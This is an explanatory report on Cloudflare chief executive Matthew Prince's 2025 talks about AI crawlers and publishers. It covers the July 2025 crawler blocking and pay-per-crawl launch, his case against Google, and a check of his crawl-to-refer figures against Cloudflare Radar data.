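# Matthew Prince's 2025 talks and interviews on AI and publishers

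## Who Matthew Prince is and where he spoke in 2025

Matthew Prince is a co-founder and the chief executive of Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company. In 2025 he gave several talks and interviews about how artificial intelligence was affecting publishers. He argued that AI systems answer questions with material they copy from websites, that people who get answers this way seldom visit the websites, and that AI companies should therefore pay for the copying. Cloudflare was building tools for that purpose, which it launched on July 1, so Prince had a commercial interest in the argument as well as unusual data about the subject.

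### Cloudflare's place on the web

Prince told much of his history to David Rubenstein, co-chairman of the investment firm Carlyle, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bernard L. Schwartz Annual Lecture With Matthew Prince of Cloudflare*. He grew up in Utah, edited the student newspaper at Trinity College in Connecticut, then attended law school in Chicago and business school at Harvard. He founded Cloudflare in 2010 with Michelle Zatlyn, a Harvard classmate, and Lee Holloway, an engineer. By April 2025 the company had about 4,500 employees and a market value of $42 billion.

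Cloudflare's customers route their web traffic through its network, which has equipment in more than 350 cities. When a person or a crawler requests a page on a customer's site, the request reaches Cloudflare first. Cloudflare can pass it on, answer it from a stored copy, or refuse it. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, whether to build a search index, train AI, or answer a user's question.

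Both kinds of request cross Cloudflare's network, so the company can count how many pages an AI company's crawlers fetch and how many visits, called referrals, come from links on that company's service. Prince repeatedly quoted the crawl-to-refer ratio, which is the number of pages fetched for each visitor sent back. Cloudflare publishes statistics from its traffic on a public site, Cloudflare Radar.

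The same position lets Cloudflare block crawlers. A site owner working alone could add code asking crawlers to stay away and then, as Fortune (2025) put it in a February interview with Prince, hope that the bots would obey. Cloudflare can stop the bots before they reach the site, provided it recognises them as crawlers.

Estimates of Cloudflare's share of the web vary. Cloudflare (2025) put it at 20 percent in its July press release. Prince told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that 20 to 30 percent of the web and 80 percent of AI companies used Cloudflare. Masters of Scale's podcast page for *Blocking AI crawlers to save the internet* describes the company as involved in more than 20 percent of all online traffic. Share of traffic differs from share of sites because a few busy sites can carry more traffic than thousands of quiet ones. The 80 percent figure is a share of companies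 and doesn't measure their share of crawling. A fifth of the web is the safer figure. That is a very large sample, but it covers only Cloudflare's customers, not sites that use a competitor or no such service.

Prince also owns The Park Record, the newspaper of his hometown, Park City. He and his wife, Tatiana, announced in March 2023 that they were buying it from Ogden Newspapers; it has published continuously since 1880, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Park City billionaire purchases Park Record newspaper* (2023). The purchase gives him a personal stake in local news, but it does not seem to have prompted the campaign. The Local News Initiative's *This tech CEO wants to save local news from the AI onslaught* (2025) traces Cloudflare's involvement to pleas from bigger publishers that were already its customers. Prince at first rolled his eyes at such calls, according to Digiday's *The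 accidental guardian*.

### The exchange of content for visitors

For decades, much of the web's publishing depended on a trade that nobody had to negotiate. Publishers tolerated search engines copying their pages because the engines sent them readers, and no money passed between them. A search engine's crawler copied a site's pages, and the engine stored the copies in an index. When a person typed in a query, the engine searched the index and showed a list of links, the "ten blue links" of Prince's talks. If the person clicked through to a site, its publisher could show them advertisements or sell them a subscription. Prince adds a non-financial return, the satisfaction of knowing that somebody is reading, which is all that many people who write online ever get.

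Google has since begun answering queries on its own results page. In a blog post for the July launch, Cloudflare described two stages, first an answer box and then, more recently, AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Prince gave Rubenstein the example of someone searching for when Rubenstein started Carlyle. Ten years earlier, that person would have gone to Wikipedia or a similar page, but now the date appears on Google's own page. A search that ends without the user opening any of the listed websites is called a zero-click search. Google's crawler still copies websites as before, but they get no visit in return from these searches.

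Chatbots interrupt the trade in more than one way. An answer engine, a service that answers a question directly instead of listing pages to visit, may show its sources, but the user has little need to open them. A crawler that gathers text to train a model departs even further from the old arrangement. Nobody has asked a question when the crawler copies the text, so there is no reader to send anywhere, and the model may draw on what it learned long afterwards without a link. The purpose of a crawler therefore came to matter as much as its owner. As part of the July launch, Cloudflare gave AI companies a way to declare whether their crawlers were for training, search or "inference", the stage at which a finished model answers a user.

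### The launch of July 1, 2025

Cloudflare announced two things on the same day, and only one of them was open to every customer.

The first was default blocking, which shuts out AI crawlers unless the site owner admits them. Cloudflare had offered a one-click block since September 2024, and more than a million customers had used it. From July 1, it asked the owner of every new domain at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers. The crawlers were blocked unless the owner chose otherwise, and the owner could change the setting at any time. MarTech's *Cloudflare rolls out a way for sites to charge AI crawlers* also says the default applies to new accounts. Existing customers who had never touched the setting still had to turn the block on.

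On July 1, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and gave existing customers an easy way to turn blocking on. This was narrower than some of the statements about it. The press release announced that AI companies would now have to obtain explicit permission from a website before scraping. In February, Prince had told Fortune that, within the first half of the year, Cloudflare would block all AI crawlers by default on the sites it protects.

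The second announcement, pay per crawl, was a test. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* presents it as a third option besides letting crawlers in free or keeping them out. Pay per crawl revives response code 402, a mostly forgotten part of the web's basic protocol that means "payment required". The site owner sets a price and picks which crawlers to charge. A crawler that asks for a page learns the price, and its operator can have it accept by including the right header, a line of machine-readable information, in the request. Cloudflare then delivers the page and confirms the charge. Payments go through Stripe, a payments company, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025).

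On July 1 the scheme was in private beta, open only to selected users, so an ordinary site owner could block a crawler but could not yet charge it. Belanger (2025), in *Pay up or stop scraping*, reported that a small number of publishers would take part, including The Associated Press, The Atlantic, BuzzFeed, Fortune, Gannett and Condé Nast. The scheme also needed buyers. Cloudflare's list of supporting companies included dozens of publishers and platforms and two small AI firms, ProRata AI and Linkup, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

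Cloudflare has since revised both parts. In July 2026, it split its single AI setting into separate ones for search crawlers, for training crawlers and for "agent" crawlers, which act in real time on a person's behalf (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). For domains joining from September 15, 2026, the default blocks training and agent crawlers from pages with advertisements but allows search crawlers. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) explains that the company is also moving from payment per crawl to payment per use, because an AI service can fetch an article once and use it a thousand times.

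### The appearances and what survives of them

The records of Prince's 2025 appearances are very uneven. The Council on Foreign Relations published a full transcript, which preserves his wording and the question that prompted each answer. Publishers were not the announced subject of that event. Bill Drozdiak, an author and journalist in the audience, asked how AI would transform Cloudflare's business, and Prince discussed customer support and security before he reached the business model of the web. A short report would leave out that sequence. The Council labels the transcript "uncorrected", and in it Prince recalls a customer warning him of planes that "can't land if your network isn't offline", the reverse of what he must have meant. Any odd word or figure in the transcript therefore needs checking against the recording.

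A short broadcast clip records Prince's words as well as a transcript does, and it also captures his tone. It is poor evidence of what he left out, because a few minutes of television leave little time for definitions or qualifications. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, printed several direct quotations from his May interview on CNBC's *Squawk Box*, but it mixed them with paraphrase and its own advice to marketers, so only the sentences in quotation marks are safe to treat as his. Long audio interviews are closer to a transcript as evidence. No Priors' *The Shifting Value of Content in the AI Age* (2025) runs 44 minutes, and the Big Technology Podcast billed its episode as a deep, technical discussion. Marketplace's *Pay-per-crawl model would make AI firms pay for the content they scrape* (2025) is a radio interview from the week after pay-per-crawl launched.

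Fortune (2025) reported from Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that Prince said Google was abusing its monopoly position in search. The sentence is a reporter's summary without quotation marks, so it is good evidence that he made the accusation but weak evidence that he used the word "abusing". The same caution applies to Lichtenberg (2025), *Cloudflare CEO warns of a ‘Black Mirror’ outcome*, and to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare* report on Prince's December count of blocked AI requests. The photo caption in Axios' *Publishers facing existential threat from AI, Cloudflare CEO says* (2025) shows that Sara Fischer interviewed him at Cannes, although some machine-written summaries name another interviewer.

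Machine summaries are useful mainly for finding things. TBPN Digest's *Cloudflare's Matthew Prince launches default AI crawler blocking* (2025), a summary of Prince's launch-day interview on the online show TBPN, describes him as considering a Cloudflare stablecoin, a digital token tied to an ordinary currency. An *Investor's Business Daily* headline of September 25 about Cloudflare issuing one supports that detail, but the summary's wording still cannot be treated as his. The weakest source is a programme entry, MIT Technology Review's *Protecting the Open Web Economy* (2025), which gives the time and topic of a 25-minute session at its EmTech MIT conference in the organisers' words.

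Many of the dates below come from Cloudflare's *Press Highlights 2025* (2025) and its running list, *Recent news*. These are publication dates, so a stage event may have taken place slightly earlier.

| Date (2025) | Host and occasion | Format | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 25 | Council on Foreign Relations, with David Rubenstein | Stage interview with audience questions | Full uncorrected transcript from the Council on Foreign Relations |
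| May 21 | CNBC, *Squawk Box* | Television interview | Short clip; quotations in PPC Land |
| June 19 | Axios at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival, with Sara Fischer | Stage interview | Report by Axios |
| July 1 | TBPN | Online show | Machine summary by TBPN Digest |
| July 10 | *Marketplace*, with Meghan McCarty Carino | Radio interview | Audio from Marketplace |
| August 4 | CNBC, *Mad Money* | Television interview, on the answer engine Perplexity | Broadcast item on the list by Cloudflare |
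| August 7 | *No Priors*, with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil | Podcast | Audio from No Priors |
| August 13 | *Big Technology Podcast*, with Alex Kantrowitz | Podcast | Audio from Big Technology Podcast |
| August 28 | *The Eric Ries Show* | Podcast | Episode on the list by Cloudflare |
| September (report of September 19) | Fortune Brainstorm Tech | Stage interview | Report by Lichtenberg |
| September 16 | WIRED, *The Big Interview* | Long interview | Published interview on the list by Cloudflare |
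| October 16 | *The Times Tech Podcast* | Podcast | Episode on the list by Cloudflare |
| October 23 | BBC Radio 4, *Radical with Amol Rajan* | Radio interview | Episode on the list by Cloudflare |
| November 4 | EmTech MIT | Conference session | Programme entry from MIT Technology Review |
| November 6 | CNBC, *Worldwide Exchange* | Television interview, on learning to use AI | Broadcast item on the list by Cloudflare |
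| November 12 | Web Summit, Lisbon, with Fortune | Stage interview | Report by Fortune |
| December 4 | WIRED event | Stage interview | WIRED's report; summary by Search Engine Land |

Some of the hosts had an interest in the outcome. Fortune, which interviewed Prince in February and again in Lisbon, supported the launch and took part in the pay per crawl test. So did Condé Nast, which owns WIRED. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who interviewed Prince in his own series of public conversations, gave Cloudflare a supporting quotation for its press release. These ties make their interviews less obvious places to look for hard questioning, but they aren't a reason to doubt the quotations.

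The launch seems to have led to few television appearances. Cloudflare's *Press Highlights 2025* (2025), in a version that stops in late July, lists no television interview with Prince in June or July, but it may not include every interview. The table omits two podcast episodes on the company's lists because their titles do not mention Prince or his job title: the New York Times's *Hard Fork* of August 1, whose title mentions only Cloudflare, and *The Rebooting Show* of October 14.

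## What he argued and how his emphasis changed

Prince made much the same argument throughout 2025, but his emphasis changed. He sketched a remedy in January, but in April he mostly described the damage to publishers. Over the summer he talked more about how AI companies might pay, and by the autumn he was directing most of his criticism at Google.

### Why he thought the old trade was failing

At the Council on Foreign Relations in April, Prince said AI would "fundamentally change the business model of the web". He said Google now answered 75 percent of queries on its own page, and chatbots sent even fewer people to publishers' sites. As a result, he argued, publishers were losing both the income from visitors and "the ego of knowing that someone is reading your stuff". He concluded that people who get nothing back for original work will stop producing it.

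AI companies would then run short of material themselves. Prince only hinted at this in April, when he said the smartest AI companies understood the problem. He was more direct on CNBC in May, where he called original content the "fuel that runs these AI engines", as PPC Land reported.

The weak step in Prince's argument is the claim that lost income will lead to less writing. His own newspaper is a partial counterexample. He told Tech Brew (2025) that he had bought The Park Record because a community needs local news, and that it "kind of breaks even, and that's fine". Many other people publish without expecting money. The argument is stronger for newsrooms that have to cover salaries and have no wealthy owner. Prince did not want AI answers to go away, and told Tech Brew that they were a better experience "for 95% of users, 95% of the time".

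The questioner in April also asked whether AI was overhyped. Prince answered "yes and no", and guessed that 99 percent of the money going into AI projects was "just getting lit on fire". He said the other 1 percent would be incredibly valuable, but he couldn't tell which 1 percent. He gave no data for this guess and didn't use it in his case for publishers.

### The case for scarcity

Prince told the Council that something had to change but offered no remedy. On CNBC a month later, he told publishers to "restrict access to content, create that scarcity" and to turn away any AI company that won't pay. An AI company has little reason to buy an article that its crawler can copy for free, so a publisher must be able to refuse access before it can set a price.

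Prince had worked out most of this before the spring. *Can this tech billionaire save the media from an AI apocalypse?* (Shontell, 2025) recounts how he described a three-part plan at the World Economic Forum in January. Publishers would see which crawlers were visiting, Cloudflare would block them all by default, and a marketplace would then sell access at high prices. Shontell noted that Prince had not fully worked out the marketplace. He wanted a web where "humans get content for free, and bots pay a lot for that content".

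Prince argued that the blocking had to cover every AI company because of what he called the sucker problem. He told the Council that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, understood that creators needed an income, but "he can't be a sucker". A company that pays for articles its rivals copy for free spends more than they do for the same material, so no company gains by paying first, even if each might be content for everyone to pay. Prince told Shontell that if publishers charged OpenAI but let the answer engine Perplexity in for free, OpenAI would call it unfair.

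He had the same complaint about the licensing deals that some publishers had already signed. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince sees trouble ahead for the open web*, written shortly before the July launch, reports that he called these deals naive. The publishers had sold access to one AI company without blocking the others. "The renewal of the deal that you signed today will be worse tomorrow," Prince said. When such a contract ends, the buyer can point out that its competitors have had the same articles for free.

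He gave no example there of a renewal that had gone badly. In September he told Tech Brew that the rates AI companies would pay had "markedly ticked up" since July. That fits his theory if the blocks caused the rise, but the evidence is his own account of private talks, and his company sells the blocking. A publisher can license its content to one AI company while blocking others, as Dotdash Meredith, later renamed People Inc., did. It struck an early deal with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Neil Vogel, still called OpenAI a "good actor" in September while using Cloudflare's blocks to gain leverage over other companies, according to Lichtenberg.

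At Cannes in June, Prince summed up the problem for Axios: "People aren't following the footnotes." He meant the source links in AI answers, which he said people ignored because they trusted the answer. He repeated the point at the same festival a year later, saying people were "not clicking on the footnotes" (Axios, *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price*, 2026).

Prince also repeatedly boasted that Cloudflare could keep crawlers out. Media executives had told him that only a lawsuit would stop the AI companies. In January he answered that Cloudflare battled the Chinese government every day and that the AI companies were "just a couple of nerds in Palo Alto". By August he was saying "I can stop some nerd in Palo Alto", in an interview that PPC Land summarised. He told Masters of Scale that the law also made AI companies easier to stop than North Korean hackers,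 who do not answer to American computer-crime law and have no corporation that anyone can sue.

Blocking a crawler is easier than keeping the content from an AI company, though. In the August interview, Prince alleged that Perplexity, after being blocked, had begun taking headlines and summaries of articles from The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, and writing its answers from those. If he was right, Perplexity could still publish something under the publisher's name even though its crawler was blocked.

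Scarcity is only worth something if the content is hard to replace. On CNBC, Prince used the example of skiing in Park City. AIM Research's *You’re Not Going to Get My Content Without Paying, Says Cloudflare CEO* gives a fuller version, in which he wants to know whether the east or west side of the mountain has better snow and would pay for "the AI engine that actually has the exclusive access" to that information. In September he gave Tech Brew the example of a sushi restaurant that only The Park Record had covered. He said an AI company learns little from the tenth report of the day's White House events, but without the local paper its chatbot can't tell a visitor from Tokyo where to eat.

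### How AI companies might pay

After the July launch, interviewers asked Prince how the money would reach publishers. He told Masters of Scale that big publishers and big AI companies would mostly negotiate for themselves, with Cloudflare only blocking crawlers. He thought Cloudflare could act as a go-between for smaller AI companies and the many small sites. Payment might be a tiny sum for each page fetched, as in pay per crawl, or a share of a common fund. He admitted he did not know which would win.

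Under the common fund, which followed Spotify's model, subscribers to AI services would pay a monthly fee, and the AI company would set aside part of it for the creators whose work it used. Prince had been less enthusiastic about this earlier in the year. When Shontell raised a similar scheme from the start-up ProRata, along with lawsuits and one-off licences, he thought none of them was enough. By October the idea was prominent enough that The Rebooting Show titled its episode with him "A Spotify model for AI", according to a list kept by Cloudflare.

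To support the comparison, Prince told Masters of Scale that the music industry took in about $8 billion a year before Apple began selling songs for 99 cents, while Spotify alone had paid musicians $10 billion in the previous year. These figures are weak evidence, because he compared a whole industry's revenue with one company's payments. American consumer prices also rose by roughly 70 percent between 2003, when Apple's store opened, and 2024, so the $8 billion would be nearly $14 billion in 2024 dollars. The history of online music does show that people will pay for something they could copy, if paying is easy enough.

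In August, Prince imagined a journalist who covered traffic in Indianapolis for a single AI service. If 10 percent of residents paid that service $20 a month, he suggested, the journalist's work could be worth $500,000 a year. Indianapolis has about 890,000 residents, so the service would collect around $21 million a year there. Paying about 43 journalists at that rate would use up all of it, leaving nothing for chips or engineers. This arrangement could support a newsroom in a city that size, but at much lower pay than his example suggests.

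His most ambitious proposal was to pay for articles that fill gaps in AI models' knowledge, which he compared to the holes in Swiss cheese. Someone would check each new article against what the models already contained, and an article that filled a gap would earn more than one that only added to what was already covered. Prince told Masters of Scale that this was technically solvable, and again cited Spotify. He said Spotify publishes a list of searches that turned up nothing satisfactory, and that some musicians make a living by writing songs to match. He hoped such payments would replace what he called the "deity" of traffic, which had led publishers to write headlines that make people anxious.

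He did not explain how anyone would measure a hole. New information can be false, and a second report that confirms the first adds little new information but makes the first more credible. The scheme would also be awkward for some of his allies, the large newspapers, which had the most to gain from blocking but might earn the least from a system that discounts whatever several of them report. At the Fortune conference in September, he said that The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times were "really not that different."

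Pay per crawl did none of this, since it charged for a fetch whatever the page contained. It also grew slowly, and was still in private beta on December 10, when Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced a way for crawlers to look up which sites were charging. Until then, a crawler had to request a page to find out whether the site charged. PPC Land wrote that Cloudflare had announced general availability on August 28, but its own timeline describes that day's release as customisable "payment required" responses.

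In July 2026 Cloudflare moved to a successor, Pay Per Use. Publishers earn money when their content appears in AI results or otherwise creates value, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) describes payment for work that shapes an AI answer. The first partners include You.com and the AI search company Ceramic.ai, both much smaller than OpenAI or Google. Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's content appears in its results and reports back on queries, citations and ranking.

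The change corrects a fault in the original design, which charged the same for a copy used in many answers as for one that gave the AI company no new information. More than half of the crawling by legitimate bots goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit, according to Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that Prince said in November 2026 that OpenAI was paying Cloudflare for hints for its crawler about when pages have changed. Pay Per Use is closer to the Spotify idea than to the Swiss cheese one, because even the tenth story about the White House earns money if an answer uses it.

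### Three futures

In August, Prince began to describe where this might lead. The best-known version comes from his September 16 WIRED interview, which Gizmodo's *Cloudflare CEO’s ‘Frighteningly Likely’ Forecast for How AI Will Ruin the Internet* describes. In one possible future, journalism and academic research die out because AI companies copy the work and nearly everyone reads the copy. Prince thought this unlikely. He said in August that human work would keep its value and that robots would not replace it for a long time.

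He found the "Black Mirror" future, named after the dystopian television series, "frighteningly likely". In it, writers and researchers would still have jobs, but a handful of AI companies would employ them, much as the Medici family paid for art and learning in fifteenth-century Florence. One company would be conservative, one liberal, one Chinese and one Indian, and each would give its subscribers its own account of the world. At the Fortune conference he imagined Altman running his own version of The Associated Press, or buying the research firms Gartner or Forrester.

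Prince wanted AI companies to become more like Netflix. Algorithms and chips would become commodities that they all had, so the companies would compete by licensing content from independent creators. A journalist with a new Taylor Swift interview might sell it to one AI company for a week and then to the rest, as studios once released films to cinemas first and to television later.

Both the future Prince feared and the one he hoped for include exclusive access. A subscriber who pays for the only service with the Park City snow report gets something other people can't, which is a mild form of the silo he warned about. Time limits on exclusives help with a celebrity interview but not with a snow report, which is worthless after a week, so a temporary exclusive on it is in effect permanent. The two futures differ more clearly in whether the writers are independent.

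When Tech Brew asked what would decide the outcome, Prince replied that licensing suited everybody. He said AI companies would find it cheaper and less risky than running newsrooms, journalists would rather choose their own stories than take orders from Altman, and neither users nor regulators wanted information split into silos. That may all be true, but it isn't enough to solve his own sucker problem, in which companies can agree that everyone should pay and still wait for someone else to start.

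Prince was about 80 percent confident that, within a year, Cloudflare could help move more than $1 billion from AI companies to creators. He said this depended on Google either letting publishers block its AI uses without leaving search or starting to pay them. He also claimed that models cut off from good content were reaching a plateau, and that some had got worse. AI models have improved quickly since then, so that part of his reasoning has not held up. According to *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* (Brady, 2026), he was still asking AI companies to pay when the year was up.

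### Google becomes the main target

In April, Prince treated Google as the mild case because it sent publishers far more visitors for each page it copied than OpenAI or Anthropic did. He introduced its figures as "the good news". After the July launch he called Google "a huge challenge", but added that it had been good for the world overall. In August he said it believed it had a "God given right" to other people's content. At Web Summit in November, he called Google the internet's great patron for 27 years, then said, "The great villain of the internet today is also Google." When asked whether Google was abusing its monopoly, Prince answered, "Totally, absolutely" (Edwards, 2025, *Cloudflare CEO says Google is abusing its monopoly in search*).

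The sucker problem explains much of the change. Once publishers could block the other AI companies, Google was the large competitor that still had free access. Prince told Digiday in the autumn that every AI company except Google was willing to pay, but that the others would not pay while Google didn't have to (Digiday's *Why Google must ‘play by the same rules’ as other AI companies*). In Lisbon a few weeks later, he said Google executives had privately agreed that Google should pay. Both statements can be true of a large company, but they rest on his reports of conversations that nobody else has described.

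Prince specifically accused Google of bundling. He told Masters of Scale that it used one crawler for five jobs: checking that pages were suitable for advertisements, indexing them for search, filling the answer box, writing AI Overviews and training Gemini, its family of AI models. A publisher that blocked the crawler would disappear from Google's search results and could lose advertising too. Google had about 90 percent of the search market, so few publishers could accept those losses. OpenAI, by contrast, ran separate crawlers for training and search, so a publisher could block one and allow the other.

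Google offers a control called Google-Extended, which people often misunderstand when they argue about bundling. A site owner adds it to the site's rules for crawlers to tell Google not to use the pages for Gemini. Google says this does not affect the site's place in search. But AI Overviews are part of search, and Google makes them from pages its search crawler collects, so a publisher that uses Google-Extended can still find its work summarised above the search results.

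In the summer, Prince correctly said that Gemini was the only one of the five jobs that a site could refuse separately. In Lisbon, according to Edwards's paraphrase, he argued that a site that kept its content from Gemini risked ranking lower in search because the same command controlled both. Google's documentation contradicts that. Some search specialists suspect that Google is less likely to cite a site it has less information about, but that concerns ranking, not whether the two controls are the same.

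Google told Fortune that its referrals had stayed stable from year to year and that it was focusing on better clicks, such as those from readers who don't leave a page immediately. It also said that sites could opt out of AI crawling without harming their referrals or advertisements. The opt-out is a fair answer to Prince's comments about Gemini, but it doesn't address his complaint about AI Overviews.

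Prince took that complaint to regulators. In October he met the Competition and Markets Authority in London, which had just given Google "strategic market status", a designation that lets the regulator look into features such as AI Overviews. He asked that Google follow the same rules for its AI products as everyone else, which he called one modest change. Google warned that heavy-handed measures could slow new products and raise costs for businesses. Prince told Digiday that Cloudflare "doesn't have a dog in the fight", though he had been franker with WIRED a month earlier, when he called the decline of the web "an existential threat to us".

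Cloudflare applied pressure of its own in July 2026, with rules due to take effect on September 15. It would treat any crawler that combined search with training as a training crawler, and block it wherever a site owner had blocked training. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, this would include owners who had only used the old single setting, although they could opt out beforehand. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* that the rules could block Google's search crawler. Some publishers therefore faced, by default, the blocking of Google that Prince had told Masters of Scale a year earlier "sucks" for them.

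On the day the rules were due, Cloudflare announced a compromise. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes controls that let a site stay in search while refusing AI training, and an "Accountable" designation. It presents these as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The controls are close to what Prince had asked for on training. But refusing training does not by itself keep a page out of AI Overviews, and Prince said in 2025 that Google offered no separate control for those.

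## His traffic figures compared with the data

Prince quoted crawl-to-refer ratios in many of his appearances to show how little publishers were getting back for their content. He consistently said that ten years earlier, Google had sent one visitor for every two pages it copied. His figures for the present changed several times during 2025, and some differ greatly from the monthly figures Cloudflare itself published in August.

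### What he quoted and what Radar recorded

The table shows pages crawled per visitor. Prince's figures come from his February interview with Shontell, the Council on Foreign Relations transcript from April, PPC Land's report of his CNBC interview in May, Engadget's *Cloudflare CEO says people aren't checking AI chatbots' source links* (which relays what he told Axios in June), and Fortune's November report. The Radar figures come from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, which covers January to July.

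| 2025 | Google, Prince | Google, Radar | OpenAI, Prince | OpenAI, Radar | Anthropic, Prince | Anthropic, Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | 3.8 | – | 1,217 | – | 286,930 |
| February | 6 | 6.3 | 250 | 1,775 | 6,000 | 271,748 |
| March | – | 14.6 | – | 2,217 | – | 121,613 |
| April | 6 | 22.5 | 250 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 130,330 |
| May | 15 | 16.7 | 1,500 | 996 | – | 114,313 |
| June | 18 | 13.1 | 1,500 | 1,656 | 60,000 | 71,283 |
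| July | – | 5.4 | – | 1,091 | – | 38,066 |
| November | 20 | – | 1,500 | – | 40,000 | – |

In February, Prince gave Shontell ratios for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as current. He was still calling them current in April, when he told the Council that Google's was "six to one today". On CNBC less than four weeks later, he said that 6:1 had been the ratio six months earlier, and in June he dated the OpenAI and Anthropic figures the same way. Cloudflare's data team probably calculated all three around the turn of the year, so the apparent jump between his April and May figures didn't happen in a month.

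Correcting the dates doesn't remove the larger conflict with Radar. Prince described a sixfold rise for OpenAI, from 250:1 to 1,500:1, but Radar's figure was already 1,217:1 in January and then fluctuated without a clear trend. For Anthropic he described a tenfold rise, from 6,000:1 to 60,000:1, while Radar's ratio fell by three quarters between January and June and kept falling in July. His June figures were fairly close to Radar's for all three companies, but his early figures for OpenAI and Anthropic were far below Radar's, which made the later ones look like a sudden deterioration.

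Anthropic's ratio fell because its chatbot, Claude, gained web search. Claude had no search when Shontell interviewed Prince, as she pointed out at the time, so it had few links to offer. Anthropic added search with clickable sources in March and extended it to all users by May. Belson says in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* that the very high and erratic ratios of the early months were probably due to sparse referrals. If a company fetches 300,000 pages and sends one visitor, a second visitor halves the ratio.

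Cloudflare has never publicly explained how Prince's figures relate to Radar's, according to PPC Land. The methods may have differed. Shontell wrote that the data team compared the page requests each company referred with the requests its AI crawlers made. That is close to Radar's method, but Shontell did not specify which crawlers or file types the team counted.

### How Radar computes the ratio

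Belson and Rhea explained the calculation in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* when Cloudflare launched the measure on July 1. Radar counts the requests for web pages, excluding images and other files, from all of a company's crawlers. It divides that number by the number of page requests that have a "Referer" header naming one of the company's websites. Browsers usually send this header to tell a site which page the visitor came from. If a company's crawlers fetch 3,000 pages and two people arrive from its chatbot's website, the ratio is 1,500:1.

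People who arrive from an app may be missing from the second count. Claude's app does not send the header, and Belson and Rhea believe other companies' apps don't either. They warn that the ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. If two more people in the example had come from the app, the true ratio would be 750:1.

PPC Land therefore treats a published ratio as an upper bound. That would be right if Cloudflare recognised every crawler, but a company can crawl without identifying itself, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing in August 2025. Those requests would be missing from the crawl count, and the published ratio would be too low.

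Radar also counts training crawlers, which never send visitors. Cloudflare says about 80 percent of AI crawling in the year to July 2025 was for training, 18 percent for search, and 2 percent for fetching pages at a user's request. If OpenAI's crawling had the same mix, its July ratio without training would be about 220:1 instead of 1,091:1. The lower ratio is a better measure of whether chatbot users click on links, but a publisher comparing what it gives away with what it gets back has reason to include training.

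But training does not explain every high ratio. PPC Land reported that PatronView, a database for researching donors, counted 35,000 fetches by Anthropic's search crawler for every visitor in its own logs and blocked the crawler.

Prince was usually talking about publishers, but the ratios cover all kinds of websites. Belson found that retailers and software companies received just over 40 percent of AI crawler traffic in October 2025. The ratios vary by industry, which users can select on Cloudflare Radar. A newspaper's own ratio could be well above or below the figure Prince quoted.

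### Why Google's ratio rose and fell

Prince attributed the rise in Google's ratio to a fall in visitors, not to more copying. "The rate that Google crawls at hasn't changed," he said on CNBC. Readers can check this claim for spring 2025 using Cloudflare's data.

According to Cloudflare, Google referred 15 percent fewer visitors to a group of news sites in April than in January. If Google had crawled at a constant rate, that drop would have raised its ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred from 3.8:1 in January to about 4.5:1 (3.8 ÷ 0.85). The April ratio was 22.5:1, which would also have required Google to crawl about five times as many pages.

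Google seems to have crawled far more. Belson reports that Googlebot, its main crawler, made just under 2.5 percent of all page requests on Cloudflare's network at the start of the year and 11 percent at its peak in late April. Over the following months Googlebot's share fell, and so did the ratio of crawls to visitors. Most of the rise that Prince described in May and June therefore came from extra crawling, and only a small part from lost visitors.

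The calculation is rough because the referral figure covers news sites and the ratio covers all of Cloudflare's customers. Crawling grew much less in another Cloudflare sample, a fixed group of customers that received 32 percent more requests from search and AI crawlers combined in April 2025 than in May 2024. The size of Google's increase in crawling is uncertain, but a 15 percent loss of visitors cannot by itself produce a sixfold rise in the ratio.

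Even so, the news sites did lose visitors. Their referrals from Google fell in March, which was unusual because traffic normally dips in July and August, according to Cloudflare. The fall coincided with Google's expansion of AI Overviews to more European countries, and in June referrals were still 9 percent below January. Google's statement that its referrals were stable from year to year doesn't directly contradict this, since Cloudflare compared months within one year and only at news sites.

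Prince's later figures for Google are harder to defend. He told Digiday in the autumn that the ratio was 18:1, and in November he said 20:1. Radar's ratio had dropped to 3:1 by mid-July and then increased slowly, according to Belson. Prince's figure of 40,000:1 for Anthropic was close to Radar's July figure and well within Radar's range for the second half of the year.

### "750 times more difficult"

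In his blog post for the July launch, Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), Prince wrote that getting traffic from Google had become almost 10 times more difficult over ten years. He wrote that getting it from OpenAI was 750 times more difficult than from "the Google of old", and from Anthropic 30,000 times more difficult. These multiples are his June ratios divided by the old Google ratio of 2:1 (18 ÷ 2 = 9, 1,500 ÷ 2 = 750 and 60,000 ÷ 2 = 30,000).

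The division is correct, but "difficult" describes the result poorly. Suppose Google fetches 200 pages from a site and sends it 100 visitors, then later fetches 1,800 pages and still sends 100. By Prince's method, traffic has become nine times harder to get. Yet the site has as many readers as before and has done no extra work apart from serving the crawler. In July, the month Prince published "almost 10" as the multiple for Google, Radar's ratio of 5.4:1 would have given 2.7.

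Total visits to newspapers fell by much less than his multiples might suggest. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, studied 30 large newspaper sites and found that traffic dropped by about 13 percent after August 2024 relative to 100 large retail sites. This figure includes people who type in a newspaper's address as well as those who come from search. The drop is a serious loss for a business that sells advertising, but they found no sign yet that publishers were posting fewer editorial jobs, the kind of decline Prince expected to follow from lost income.

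### Newer figures

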